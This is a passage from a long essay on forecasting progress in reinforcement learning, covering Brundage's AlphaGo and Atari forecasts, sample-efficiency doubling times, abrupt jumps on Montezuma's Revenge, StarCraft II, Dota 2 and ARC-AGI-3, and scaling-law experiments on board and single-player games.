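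The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, draws a different lesson. He argues that AlphaGo contained little new technology yet broke the trend in playing strength, so smooth progress in the inputs did not produce smooth progress in the result. Brundage could accept most of this and still say that the trend people were watching came from small teams with small computers. They disagree mainly about whether anyone could have known in advance which inputs to track, and the 2014 and 2015 forecasts suggest that few people did.

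### A hardware forecast for Lee Sedol

Brundage also extrapolated AlphaGo's rating for its match against Lee Sedol. Lee was rated around 3,500, well above AlphaGo's 3,168. But DeepMind had measured AlphaGo's rating at two seconds a move, and in the match the program would have about five minutes, or 150 times as long. Brundage assumed that extra thinking time would help as much as extra chips had, extended that trend, and found that AlphaGo might reach about Lee's level with no other improvement.

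The projected rating depends on which hardware data are used to estimate the slope. Between 8 and 280 chips, each tenfold increase added about 180 points, which projects to a rating of 3,560 with 150 times the computing power. Using only the 64-chip and 280-chip versions gives about 3,950. Brundage warned that returns might shrink at higher skill levels, and later experiments on small board games could examine this under much tighter control.

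Brundage judged that AlphaGo had "a very good chance" of winning, and it won 4–1. That score corresponds to a lead of about 240 rating points, although five games leave a wide margin of error. His forecast was sound and he published it before the first game, but the result does not cleanly test the hardware trend, because DeepMind had also spent the five months since the Fan Hui match improving the program, and Brundage had counted on that too.

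## Atari scores and learning speed

In April 2016, Brundage plotted the best scores that RL programs had achieved on Atari video games and extended the trend by eye. He repeated the exercise in January 2017, adding probabilities, and evaluated the forecast a year later. Few forecasts in RL have such a complete record. The best score at the end of 2017 fell inside his range, but the program that achieved it had trained on over a hundred times as much data as most earlier ones. The forecast would have been far off if programs had been limited to comparable resources.

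The standard test has 57 games for the Atari 2600 console. Researchers train a program separately on each game, normally with the same settings, and take the median of its human-normalised scores. The modern series starts with DQN, a DeepMind program from 2015 that learned from screen pixels. DQN used a neural network to estimate the future score from each joystick action, and it stored past play so that it could learn from the same experience more than once. After 200 million frames of each game, about 39 days of continuous play, its median score was 79%.

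### Brundage's forecasts for 2016 and 2017

In May 2016 Brundage forecast that the median Atari score would reach 190 to 250% by the end of the year, and he later judged that this had been about right. That judgment depended on UNREAL, a DeepMind program with a median of 250%. But *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016) reports that UNREAL's developers tried 50 random combinations of settings on each game. Brundage excluded UNREAL for this reason in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), which left a best score for 2016 of about 150%, well below his range.

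Scores also depend on how the game starts. With *no-op starts*, the program first does nothing for a random number of moves, up to 30. With *human starts*, it takes over at a random point in an expert's game, which is harder. Brundage had specified no-op starts, but *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) lists 250% as UNREAL's result from human starts and 331% as its result from no-op starts. The 2016 forecast was therefore too low if UNREAL is counted and too high otherwise.

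Brundage gave an 80% chance that the best median score at the end of 2017 would be between 300 and 500%. Linear growth would put it near the bottom of that range and exponential growth nearer the top. He thought exponential growth was more likely, and gave a 60% chance that the median would be between 400 and 500%. He also gave a 60% chance that the best mean score would be between 1,500 and 4,000%. The best mean he knew of was 877%, from the program in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (2016), which had trained on 200 million frames.

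The outcome depended largely on two DeepMind programs. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six improvements to DQN and reached a median of 223% on 200 million frames, using one graphics chip. Ape-X ran 360 copies of a game at once, while a single learner concentrated on the most surprising experiences. Horgan and colleagues trained it on 22.8 billion frames per game, 114 times as many as Rainbow, and it reached 434%. They also varied the number of copies from 8 to 256 on six games. Scores kept rising with more copies even though the learner made the same number of updates each time, so the additional experience was clearly useful.

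Brundage asked Marc Bellemare, the lead developer of the Atari test suite, to help judge the forecasts. Bellemare agreed that Ape-X had the best results, but thought all three forecasts would be false if one compared programs using equal amounts of compute.

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Brier score, any resources | Brier score, equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 300–500% | 80% | 0.04 (true) | 0.64 (false) |
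| Median of 400–500% | 60% | 0.16 (true) | 0.36 (false) |
| Mean of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | 0.16 (true) | 0.36 (false) |
| Average | | 0.12 | 0.45 |

Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, so the forecasts were good as worded but poor with compute held fixed. The forecast for the mean is the hardest to judge, because the programs with very high means had used 300 million frames, only somewhat more than the usual 100 or 200 million. If we count that forecast as true and the other two as false, the average score is 0.39.

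The test was also smaller than three forecasts would suggest, because the two ranges for the median overlap, and any result between 400 and 500% makes both forecasts true. Brundage in effect gave 60% to that range, 20% to a median between 300 and 400%, and 20% to everything else. He also forgot to specify some of the test conditions. Ape-X scored 358% from human starts, which would make the narrower forecast false and raise the average from 0.12 to 0.19.

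Brundage's other eight resolved forecasts average 0.25. They include misses on Montezuma's Revenge and StarCraft, and an easy success, a 95% forecast that there would be no human-level AI by the end of the year. He reports 0.22 for the whole set, but his sum counts a twelfth forecast as a miss even though he had marked it as not applicable. Without it, the eleven forecasts average 0.21, or 0.30 with compute held fixed.

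Brundage concluded that his forecasts from quantitative trends had done better than those based on experts' enthusiasm or his own sense of which fields were "hot". That is true of the forecasts as worded, but with compute held fixed, the trend forecasts did worse. Most of the earlier programs had trained on about 200 million frames with modest hardware, so his graph mainly showed progress on roughly constant resources. The score he extrapolated was about right only because DeepMind used far more resources, an increase the trend did not predict.

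One of the eight forecasts concerned learning speed. Brundage gave a 70% chance that a program would match A3C, a DeepMind program from 2016, using 5% as much data. He and Bellemare eventually agreed that Rainbow had done this, but they struggled to find out how much data A3C had used. Bellemare first assumed 320 million frames, which meant Rainbow had used 7 or 8% as much data and the forecast was wrong. A comparison of two other papers then suggested that A3C had used about a billion frames, enough for the forecast to be correct.

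### Measuring learning speed

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, studied this question more systematically by fixing a score and counting the frames each program took to reach it. A program that reaches the score in half as many frames has twice the sample efficiency. A doubling in sample efficiency is easier to interpret than a doubled score, since going from 100% to 200% might be easy in one game and nearly impossible in another.

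Dorner read the number of frames off published training curves. For each new paper, he recorded the best efficiency anyone had achieved by that date, and he fitted an exponential to these values. Papers that set no record therefore still affected the fit, and a long period without progress lengthened the doubling time. He did the same for the final scores of four programs, and also tried other ways of fitting the curve.

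| Score to reach | Doubling time, main method | Record-setting papers only | Record followed continuously to August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 10.8 months | 8.2 | 12.2 |
| Double DQN (2015) | 9.9 months | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Dueling DQN (2015) | 15.4 months | 14.0 | 17.0 |
| C51 (2017) | 17.8 months | 1.2 | 42.6 |

The main method gives doubling times of 10 to 18 months. Most of the estimates are reasonably stable, but the one for C51 is close to useless, because the record at that level changed only once in three years. Extending it for five years gives an improvement of less than threefold or more than a quadrillionfold, depending on the method.

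Doubling times varied more for simulated robots. They ranged from 5 to 24 months when the program received exact information such as joint positions, and from 4 to 9 months, measured over a shorter period, when it had to learn from images. The choice of target score had a large effect. For a one-legged hopping robot, the doubling time was 24 months for a score of 1,000 and 8 months for a score of 3,000. One of the image-based trends implied that a simulated walker would learn to score 400 from a single observation within six and a half years. Dorner points out that this is almost certainly impossible, so the exponential trend has to end before then.

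These estimates also probably overstate how fast progress was. Early developers mostly cared about final scores and had little reason to use fewer frames, and Dorner couldn't retune their programs to see how quickly they might have learned. DQN's training curve also fell further short of its reported best score than most other programs' curves did of theirs, which makes the starting point look worse.

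Dorner's figures for scores help explain the two verdicts on Brundage's forecasts. From 2015 to 2020, the largest number of frames used per game rose 450-fold, from 200 million to 90 billion, doubling about every seven months. In playing time, that is an increase from 39 days to 47.6 years. (Dorner gives the first figure as 38.6 hours, but it should be 38.6 days.) Faster simulation made this practical. DQN took nine and a half days to process its 200 million frames, while DeepMind's MuZero processed 20 billion in 12 hours.

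The best median score doubled about every 12 months with no limit on training frames, and every 23 months with 200 million frames. Dorner attributes roughly half of this progress to more data and half to better algorithms and more compute, although there are too few data points to estimate either doubling time well. Starting from Brundage's figure of 150% for the end of 2016, a 23-month doubling time gives 215% a year later, close to Rainbow's 223%. A 12-month doubling time gives 300%, well below Ape-X's score. Dorner's data include both programs, so this isn't an independent test, but it does show how much the forecast depended on future training budgets.

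### The standstill of 2016

Progress was much less regular than the doubling times suggest. It was fast in 2015, when, for example, *Prioritized Experience Replay* roughly doubled learning speed by learning more often from surprising experiences, and raised the median score of an improved DQN from 111% to 128%. But C51 came out more than a year and a half after Dueling DQN and was only slightly better. In Horgan and colleagues' comparison, C51 scores 178%, compared with 172% for a version of Dueling DQN with prioritised replay.

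Brundage made his first forecast early in this standstill, when the latest points on his graph came from a very good year. Dorner suggests that researchers had used up most of the easy improvements by the end of 2015. C51 then provided new ones by estimating the whole range of possible future scores, whereas earlier programs had estimated only the average. Rainbow, which came out a few months later, used the same idea. Progress stalled again soon afterwards, and Dorner found no improvement in 2020 on the 2018 learning-speed record for the full set of games.

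Some of the gains also came from retuning old programs to learn from very little data. Researchers improved Rainbow's efficiency more than tenfold on a smaller set of games, mainly by making it update its network more often. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) reports that a simple change let DQN-type programs match their usual results in games such as Pong and Hero with 5 to 10% of the data. Dorner warns that this kind of tuning probably has diminishing returns, so a trend that includes it may slow once developers have tuned everything carefully.

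### Extending the trend to 2026

Dorner's study came out in February 2021, 70 months before December 2026. If efficiency had doubled every 18 months since then, programs would now need about one-fifteenth as many frames to reach the same score. If it had doubled every 10 months, they would need 1/128 as many. Forecasting this far ahead is demanding because the period is slightly longer than the five and a half years of data behind the forecast.

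The first big improvement came within a year, when *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which learns to predict how a game will develop and searches possible futures before acting. On the 26 games of the Atari 100K benchmark, which allows 100,000 actions (400,000 frames) per game, EfficientZero reached a median human-normalized score of 109% and a mean of 194%. DQN had scored 96% and 220% on the same games with 500 times as much data. The median doesn't reflect EfficientZero's very weak results in some games, such as Private Eye, where it scored 97 points and the human reference player scored 69,571.

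*Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (Schmidt and Schmied, 2021) came close to the original Rainbow's median Atari score with one-twentieth of the data.

The best check comes from Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*. Their program, BBF, has a larger network than DQN and partly resets it at intervals to keep it from overfitting to early experience. It makes eight updates for every action, while DQN makes one for every four actions. They developed BBF on the 26 benchmark games and then tested it on 29 others. The new games were considerably harder for both programs, but on each set BBF roughly matched DQN with 500 times less data. This makes it unlikely that BBF's developers had merely fitted it to the benchmark.

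We can work out a doubling time from each of these comparisons.

| Performance matched | Frames, earlier program | Frames, later program | Reduction | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 26 games | DQN, 2015: 200 million | EfficientZero, 2021: 400,000 | 500 times | 9 months |
| DQN, 55 games | DQN, 2015: 200 million | BBF, 2023: 400,000 | 500 times | 11 months |
| DQN, 55 or 57 games | Rainbow, 2017: 7 million | BBF, 2023: 400,000 | 17.5 times | 16 months |
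| Rainbow partway through training, 55 games | Rainbow, 2017: 80 million | BBF, 2023: 4 million | 20 times | 16 months |
| Rainbow, nearly | Rainbow, 2017: 200 million | Schmidt and Schmied, 2021: 10 million | 20 times | 11 months |

All of these doubling times are close to Dorner's range of 10 to 18 months, which is impressive for a trend based on so few programs. The comparisons that start from DQN are the least independent, because they include years he used to fit his trend. Schwarzer and colleagues also describe BBF as matching 256 hours of DQN's training in two hours, which would lengthen the 11 months in the second row to 14. After Rainbow, efficiency in reaching DQN's score improved more slowly than expected. Dorner's 11-month doubling time for that score implied about a seventyfold improvement by May 2023, but the actual improvement was 17.5-fold.

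BBF probably reached the low end of the forecast for 2026 more than three years early. Schwarzer and colleagues found that, to reach human level on the 26 games, it needed at least 16 times fewer frames than several earlier programs, including Rainbow and a leading program from 2018. The high end, a 128-fold improvement, is much further away. Starting from Rainbow's 7 million frames, it would mean matching DQN after about 55,000 frames, or 15 minutes of play.

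Compute accounts for part of the improvement. BBF makes 32 times as many updates per action as DQN, and its network is larger. But it plays far less, so its total number of updates is only about a sixteenth of DQN's, and it trains in about ten hours on half of a modern graphics chip. So far, developers have therefore been able to reduce the data needed with fairly little extra computation.

### Why later results are hard to compare

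Recent gains on the 26 games look modest. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five BBF networks together and averaged their estimates. The combined program scored 96% of human level, compared with 84% for a single BBF, but used about eight times as much compute. These figures are *interquartile means*, which average the middle half of the scores. Both programs made only two updates per action to save compute. BBF had already passed 100% in 2023 with eight updates per action.

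We can't turn the rise from 84% to 96% into a doubling time like Dorner's, because the final scores don't show how many frames the new program took to reach 84%.

A newer program doesn't necessarily hold the record. In Breakout, the program in *NASDAQ* (2026) scored 17 points after 400,000 frames, while EfficientZero had scored 414 in 2021. Someone who plotted only each year's new programs could easily conclude that the field had gone backwards.

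Other recent work uses different sets of games. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) has results for ten challenging games after 200 million frames, and *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* uses 56 of the standard 57 because one was unavailable in the software. We can't add the ten-game result to the old series, because choosing only hard games can change the median completely. Leaving out one game hardly affects it.

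The rules have changed as well. Many researchers now use *sticky actions*, where the game has a 25% chance of repeating the program's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* tested Rainbow under stricter rules that included sticky actions, on a scale where 100% is the human world record. Rainbow's median score fell from 4.2% to 2.6%, a drop almost as large as the gap between DQN and Rainbow under matching rules. A forecaster who missed the rule change could mistake the drop for the loss of more than two years' progress. BBF's scores hardly changed with sticky actions, so we can't correct for the new rules by subtracting a fixed amount from every program's score.

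Schwarzer and colleagues have proposed a target that would avoid most of these problems: matching Rainbow's final performance on 55 games, with sticky actions, after two hours of play. That is 1/500 of the data Rainbow used. Extrapolating from Rainbow's publication in October 2017 with Dorner's doubling times gives a date for reaching the target between spring 2025 and spring 2031. Feigenbaum and colleagues tested only the 26 easier games, so their results don't show how close anyone is.

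## Games where progress came in jumps

A program's median score across the 57 Atari games can double while it still scores zero on one of them. For years that game was usually Montezuma's Revenge, on which DQN averaged zero points. Repeated scores of zero give no trend to extrapolate, so a forecaster has to guess when scores will start to rise. Forecasters had the same problem with professional-level play in StarCraft II and Dota 2, and with ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games on which the best AI models went from under 1% in March 2026 to over 60% in early September.

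People explain these jumps in two ways. The ability itself may have appeared suddenly, or it may have grown steadily while the score was too coarse to show it. In the second case, a finer measure would have given some warning.

### How steady gains can look like a jump

In Fogelson and colleagues' model, one error ruins a task, so a program that gets each step of a ten-step game right with probability p wins with probability p^10.

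| Chance of getting each step right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 11% | 35% |
| Average steps before the first mistake | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Logarithm (base 10) of the chance of winning | −3.0 | −2.2 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

If the program moves one column to the right each year, its win rate rises by less than three percentage points in the first two years and by 24 in the fourth. Partial credit for completed steps rises earlier, and the logarithm of the win rate rises most in the first year. That logarithm is hard to estimate, however, when wins are rare. A program that wins 0.1% of the time will usually win none of its first hundred games, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

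In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues made a similar argument about language models. Some models had seemed to learn arithmetic suddenly as they grew larger. When Schaeffer's team gave credit for partly correct answers, much of the suddenness disappeared. This is a good reason to distrust a jump in a pass rate, but the jump still matters to anyone who needs a fully correct answer. A forecaster also has to choose the finer measure beforehand and know what score on it corresponds to winning.

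### Montezuma's Revenge

The player guides an explorer through an underground pyramid. To earn the first points, the explorer must climb down ladders, jump over a rolling skull and reach a key, and a bad jump or a long fall is fatal. DQN explored by occasionally pressing a random button. That works in Breakout, where the ball soon hits a brick by accident, but random presses almost never get the explorer to the key. Without rewards, DQN couldn't learn which actions were better, so more practice barely helped. The ten-step model doesn't fit this case well, because p was hardly improving.

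In 2016 a DeepMind team led by Marc Bellemare gave the program a bonus for reaching screens it had rarely visited. With the bonus, it found 15 of the 24 rooms in the pyramid's first level, compared with two without it. By 2018 the best average score without human demonstrations was about 3,700 points, 78% of the human reference score of 4,753.

Brundage gave a 70% chance that a program would exceed 120% of the human score by the end of 2017, and noted that some scores were already near 75%. No program did so reliably. His review mentions a 2016 system that scored well above 120% in a single run, but runs with other random starting points and settings didn't reproduce the result. The forecast hadn't specified an average, so on the most generous reading it was already true when he made it. Brundage marked it false because researchers usually report averages, which gives the forecast a Brier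 score of 0.49. A score of 75% was also weak evidence that 120% was within reach, since getting the next reward could require another long sequence of precise moves.

OpenAI passed the 120% mark in October 2018, ten months after the deadline, with *random network distillation*. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. Its error is larger on new screens than on familiar ones, so the error can serve as a bonus for exploring. The program averaged 8,152 points, or 172% of the human score, and its best run visited all 24 rooms.

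A month later Uber's AI laboratory announced Go-Explore, which saves the game at places it has reached. It then restores one of those saves and explores from there, so it doesn't have to replay the whole route. A network then learns to repeat the best routes reliably. Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points, and over 650,000 when its developers supplied some knowledge of the game.

In September 2018, a forecaster extrapolating unaided scores on Montezuma's Revenge would not have predicted the jump that followed. In July, however, OpenAI had trained a program from one recording of a person playing. The program started practicing near the end of the recording, moved to earlier starting points as it succeeded, and reached 74,500 points. A forecaster could have concluded from this that a network could play the game once it was shown the route, and that the remaining problem was finding the route.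 That would justify a higher probability of a breakthrough, but not a prediction of when it would happen.

The jump in progress on Montezuma's Revenge was mostly real. Measured by rooms reached instead of points, the largest advance came in 2016, two years before the average score passed the human one. A finer measure would therefore have helped with prediction, but the move from two rooms to 15 was also abrupt, and it came from a new way of exploring.

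### StarCraft II and Dota 2

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time without seeing most of the map. DeepMind's first RL programs for the full game, in August 2017, couldn't beat even the easiest built-in opponent. In September 2018 Tencent researchers reported beating the hardest one, which cheats. That was still far from professional play, and public results that November gave little reason to expect a professional to lose within a month. On 19 December DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz 5–0.

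Brundage had given a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional by the end of 2018. DeepMind's AlphaStar did so 12 days before the deadline, but DeepMind didn't announce the result until 24 January 2019, so the forecast would have looked wrong at New Year. It still came true, because it concerned when the win would happen and didn't require a public match. The match conditions were open to dispute, since AlphaStar could view all the visible parts of the map at once. It lost an exhibition game in January when it had to move the camera as people do. Brundage had admitted that he didn't know the best way to define such a match. His Brier score is 0.25 whether or not the win counts, but by January 2018 he had also turned the forecast into a bet, where the wording matters more.

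AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games, then improved through RL in a league of programs that played each other. For the first version, DeepMind used 16 of Google's AI chips per program for 14 days. The version of October 2019 used 32 chips per program for 44 days, about six times as many chip-days. Imitation alone put that later version above 84% of ranked human players, and RL raised it above 99.8%. Its rating climbed throughout training, so the jump looks smaller in the project's own data. Before the project, however, forecasters had no comparable series of ratings to extrapolate and, as with AlphaGo, would have had to predict DeepMind's investment.

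Match results in Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, are a clearer example of a coarse measure. OpenAI Five learned entirely through self-play, with rewards for intermediate achievements as well as for winning. It lost two public games to professional players in August 2018, then beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019, with both sides limited to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. Between those events, its total training compute grew about eightfold, and its experience grew from about 10,000 to 45,000 years of simulated play. The April version beat the August one 99.9% of the time, equivalent to a 1,200-point Elo lead.

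OpenAI tracked the program's playing strength during training, and it rose fairly steadily. Anyone with that curve and the August results could have made a sensible estimate of when the program would beat professionals. OpenAI had said it would keep training it, but the public had only the two losses, which didn't show how fast the program was improving.

### ARC-AGI-3

Each game in ARC-AGI-3 shows a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and accepts a few keys or clicks, with no instructions and no stated goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, kept only games that at least two of ten human testers had finished on their first attempt. It describes the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The score for each completed level is

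(human actions / AI actions)²,

so a model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In the paper's example of a five-level game, the first level is worth only a fifteenth of the total.

Under these rules, early progress barely changes the score. A model that completed only the first level of every game, using four times the human number of actions, would score 1/16 × 1/15, or about 0.4%. A model that needed six times the human number would score zero, because the foundation stops each attempt at five times that number. The best model at launch scored 0.50%, which could mean it had learned a little about many games, a lot about one, or almost nothing.

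Most of the later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The standard setup gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry its own notes forward. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
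| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

A forecaster at the beginning of June would have seen no upward trend. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43%, and the blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* gives Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 0.18%. AI Impacts measures a jump by the number of years of earlier progress it equals. That measure would not work for the later rise, because it would divide the rise by an earlier rate of progress that was zero or negative.

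By April, Duke University researchers had built software to help models play, and with it Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, it scored zero with or without the software. *ARC-AGI-3* reasonably treats this as evidence that specially designed software doesn't generalise. The first result also showed that the model could read the grid and play at least one game well, so its near-zero overall score understated its ability.

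By the end of July there was much more evidence. The standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, and the oldest part of its record when a game ran long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games and a pair of Claude models scored 99%.

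Those games are easier than the private ones used for official scores, and Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games and kept the better result. Even so, a forecaster in August knew that existing models could do far better than the official record of 30%. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% in September was therefore less surprising than it looks in the table.

The 99.9% score and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% come from different setups, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, though many reports compare them directly. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The earlier rise to 30.2% may not be a perfect comparison either. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features available to Claude.

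### Did the models jump?

Settings can't explain the whole rise, since scores on the standard setup went from 0.5% to 81% in under eight months. Converting each score to odds (the score divided by its distance from 100%) spreads the gains more evenly, but the trend still isn't a straight line and is still flat in the spring. The record odds rose about 17-fold between launch and 9 July, fivefold in the next 15 days, another fourfold by 2 September, and about another 2.5-fold by 9 November.

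Missing scores make the July jump look steeper. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Fable-class models reached about 20%. If those models included Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June, then a model that could score well above 7.8% was available a month before GPT-5.6 Sol set the record with that score.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an almost binary pattern, in which a model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works. On the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that models would need many more actions than people even when they solved these games. A steady fall in the number of actions would have supported the coarse-measure explanation. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) also reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no earlier model had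 beaten.

The jumps seem to be real within individual games, and the overall score rises as models learn how to play more of them. The games all require exploration, memory and planning, so a model that improves at those can start solving many games at once. If the games required very different skills, the average would probably climb gradually. A count of completed levels would have been a better early measure than the official score, but it would still have missed a model that was close to learning how to play a game.

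The choice of which systems to follow can also make progress appear to jump. On the first ARC-AGI test, a set of static puzzles, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o over four years, and that o3 then scored 75.7% in December 2024. At the earlier rate, going from 5% to 75.7% would have taken 57 years. But the winner of a 2020 contest had already scored about 20%, using a search through hand-written operations, and the best contest entry of 2024 scored 53.5%. At that rate, contest entries would have reached 75.7% in less than three more years. The private test sets weren't identical, but a forecaster who watched every method would have been much less surprised by o3's score than one who watched only OpenAI's general models.

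### How much was reinforcement learning

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five provide clear evidence of what RL contributed, but its contribution is much harder to tell with ARC-AGI-3. In a preview contest in summer 2025, the winning program from Tufa Labs used RL to train a small network to predict which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, mostly by trying many actions. Tufa Labs also won the 2026 contest, with 72.56% on a different set of games.

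*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another 2026 entry, which scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Its language model tested guesses about each game's rules and saved what it learned in files, without any training on the test games. One version switched to RL-trained weights six hours into a nine-hour run. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, so even here the share due to RL is unknown.

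The ARC-AGI-3 scores of the leading companies' models don't separate the effect of RL from that of a stronger base model or better memory. Scores also depend on which games a model practised on. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that companies had trained models on tasks resembling the earlier ARC tests, perhaps unintentionally. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the tests' number code for colours without being given it. If developers have since used RL on invented games that resemble ARC-AGI-3, part of the 2026 rise came from that practice, and forecasters should expect a smaller rise on very different games.

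## Controlled experiments on scaling

In computer chess, compute and algorithms improved over the same decades, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Experiments can separate the two by running one training method with different amounts of compute. Researchers then fit a formula, called a *scaling law*, to the results. If the law holds, a few small runs are enough to predict the score of a large one. Because the law relates scores to compute rather than time, it doesn't predict when researchers will reach a given score.

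### Board games

Brundage had warned that extra hardware might help AlphaGo less at higher levels of skill. Hex is a good game for examining this. Two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and an existing program plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so researchers know the highest possible level of play on those boards.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones varied the size of the network and the length of training, and kept most other settings fixed, including how far the program searched before each move. On every board, the best rating for a given amount of compute was flat at first, then climbed by about 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, and levelled off at perfect play, with no sudden jumps. At that slope, a program with twice its opponent's compute wins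 about 70% of games. Jones rounds this to two thirds, which is how often a player would win by drawing twice as many random numbers as its opponent if the highest number won.

Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones also fitted the law to small boards only and used it to predict results on larger ones. The predictions quickly became accurate as the fit included more small boards. Extrapolating from 7×7 to 9×9 was a serious test, because the larger game takes about 49 times as much compute to master.

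The slope doesn't carry over to other games, though. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, used the same method on Connect Four and Pentago, a game of five in a row. They varied network width and the amount of training, and left nearly all other settings at the software's defaults. Ratings in both games rose by about 220 points per tenfold increase in compute, less than half the slope in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why, but the games differ, and Jones had also made the networks deeper as they grew.

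They also found that the best network size grew steadily with compute. When they extrapolated this trend to the compute DeepMind had used for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the predicted best size was much larger than either program's network. Either the relationship changes at larger scales or DeepMind's networks were too small for their compute budgets, and this comparison isn't enough to tell which.

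### Games without an opponent

Single-player games have no Elo rating, and their scores can rise very unevenly. In the shooting game StarPilot, a program earns one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for reaching the end of the level. It has to learn to aim and dodge to score 5 or 10, but needs little more skill to score 15 or 20.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, avoided this problem by using compute itself as the measure. They defined a program's *intrinsic performance*, I, as the least compute that any network of the same family needs to reach the same score. They kept the training method fixed within each game while varying the size of the network, N, and the number of interactions with the game, E. The results followed

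I^(−β) = (N₀/N)^a + (E₀/E)^b,

where the other letters are constants fitted separately for each game. A small network limits performance however long it plays, and a large one is limited by too little play. From this law, they estimated that an infinitely wide network would match their largest one at StarPilot with about half as much play.

Under this approach, the law can't predict a score nobody has reached yet. It can predict the best network size for a larger compute budget, but not how well that network will play. Hilton and colleagues did find a usable score in CoinRun, where the program either collects a coin or fails. On the easy version, a tenfold increase in compute cut the number of failures per success by a factor of about 2.5.

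The constants also varied widely between tasks. A network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training to use compute efficiently on a one-on-one version of Dota 2 as on recognising handwritten digits. If compute doubled every year, a forecast for Dota 2 that used the constants from digit recognition would be about 11 years too early.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, say that earlier studies rarely checked their predictions on larger runs. They gave programs Elo ratings in two single-player games, StarPilot and the exploration and survival game Craftax, by having every pair of programs play the same 1,024 levels, with the higher score winning each level. They fitted a straight line to ratings over a hundredfold range of compute and tested it on runs 10 and 100 times larger than the largest in the fit.

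| Game | Compute beyond the fit | Predicted rating | Actual rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10 times | 1,152 | 1,111 | +41 |
| StarPilot | 100 times | 1,392 | 1,312 | +80 |
| Craftax | 10 times | 2,043 | 2,088 | −45 |
| Craftax | 100 times | 2,267 | 2,186 | +81 |

These are good predictions for such a long extrapolation. An error of 80 points means the largest programs played about as well as the line predicted for a bit less than half their compute. But in Craftax, with the network size that the law recommended, the last tenfold increase in compute added 123 points instead of the predicted 224. The error at 10 times the compute was in the other direction, so it didn't indicate this slowdown.

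Ordinary game scores extrapolated much worse than ratings in both games. Ratings are fairly predictable but hard to interpret, since a rating of 2,186 doesn't show which parts of Craftax the program can play. Over one range of compute, programs lost a skill as they improved. They learned to enter the dungeon, which earned more, and stopped fighting the enemies outside.

### A curve with a ceiling

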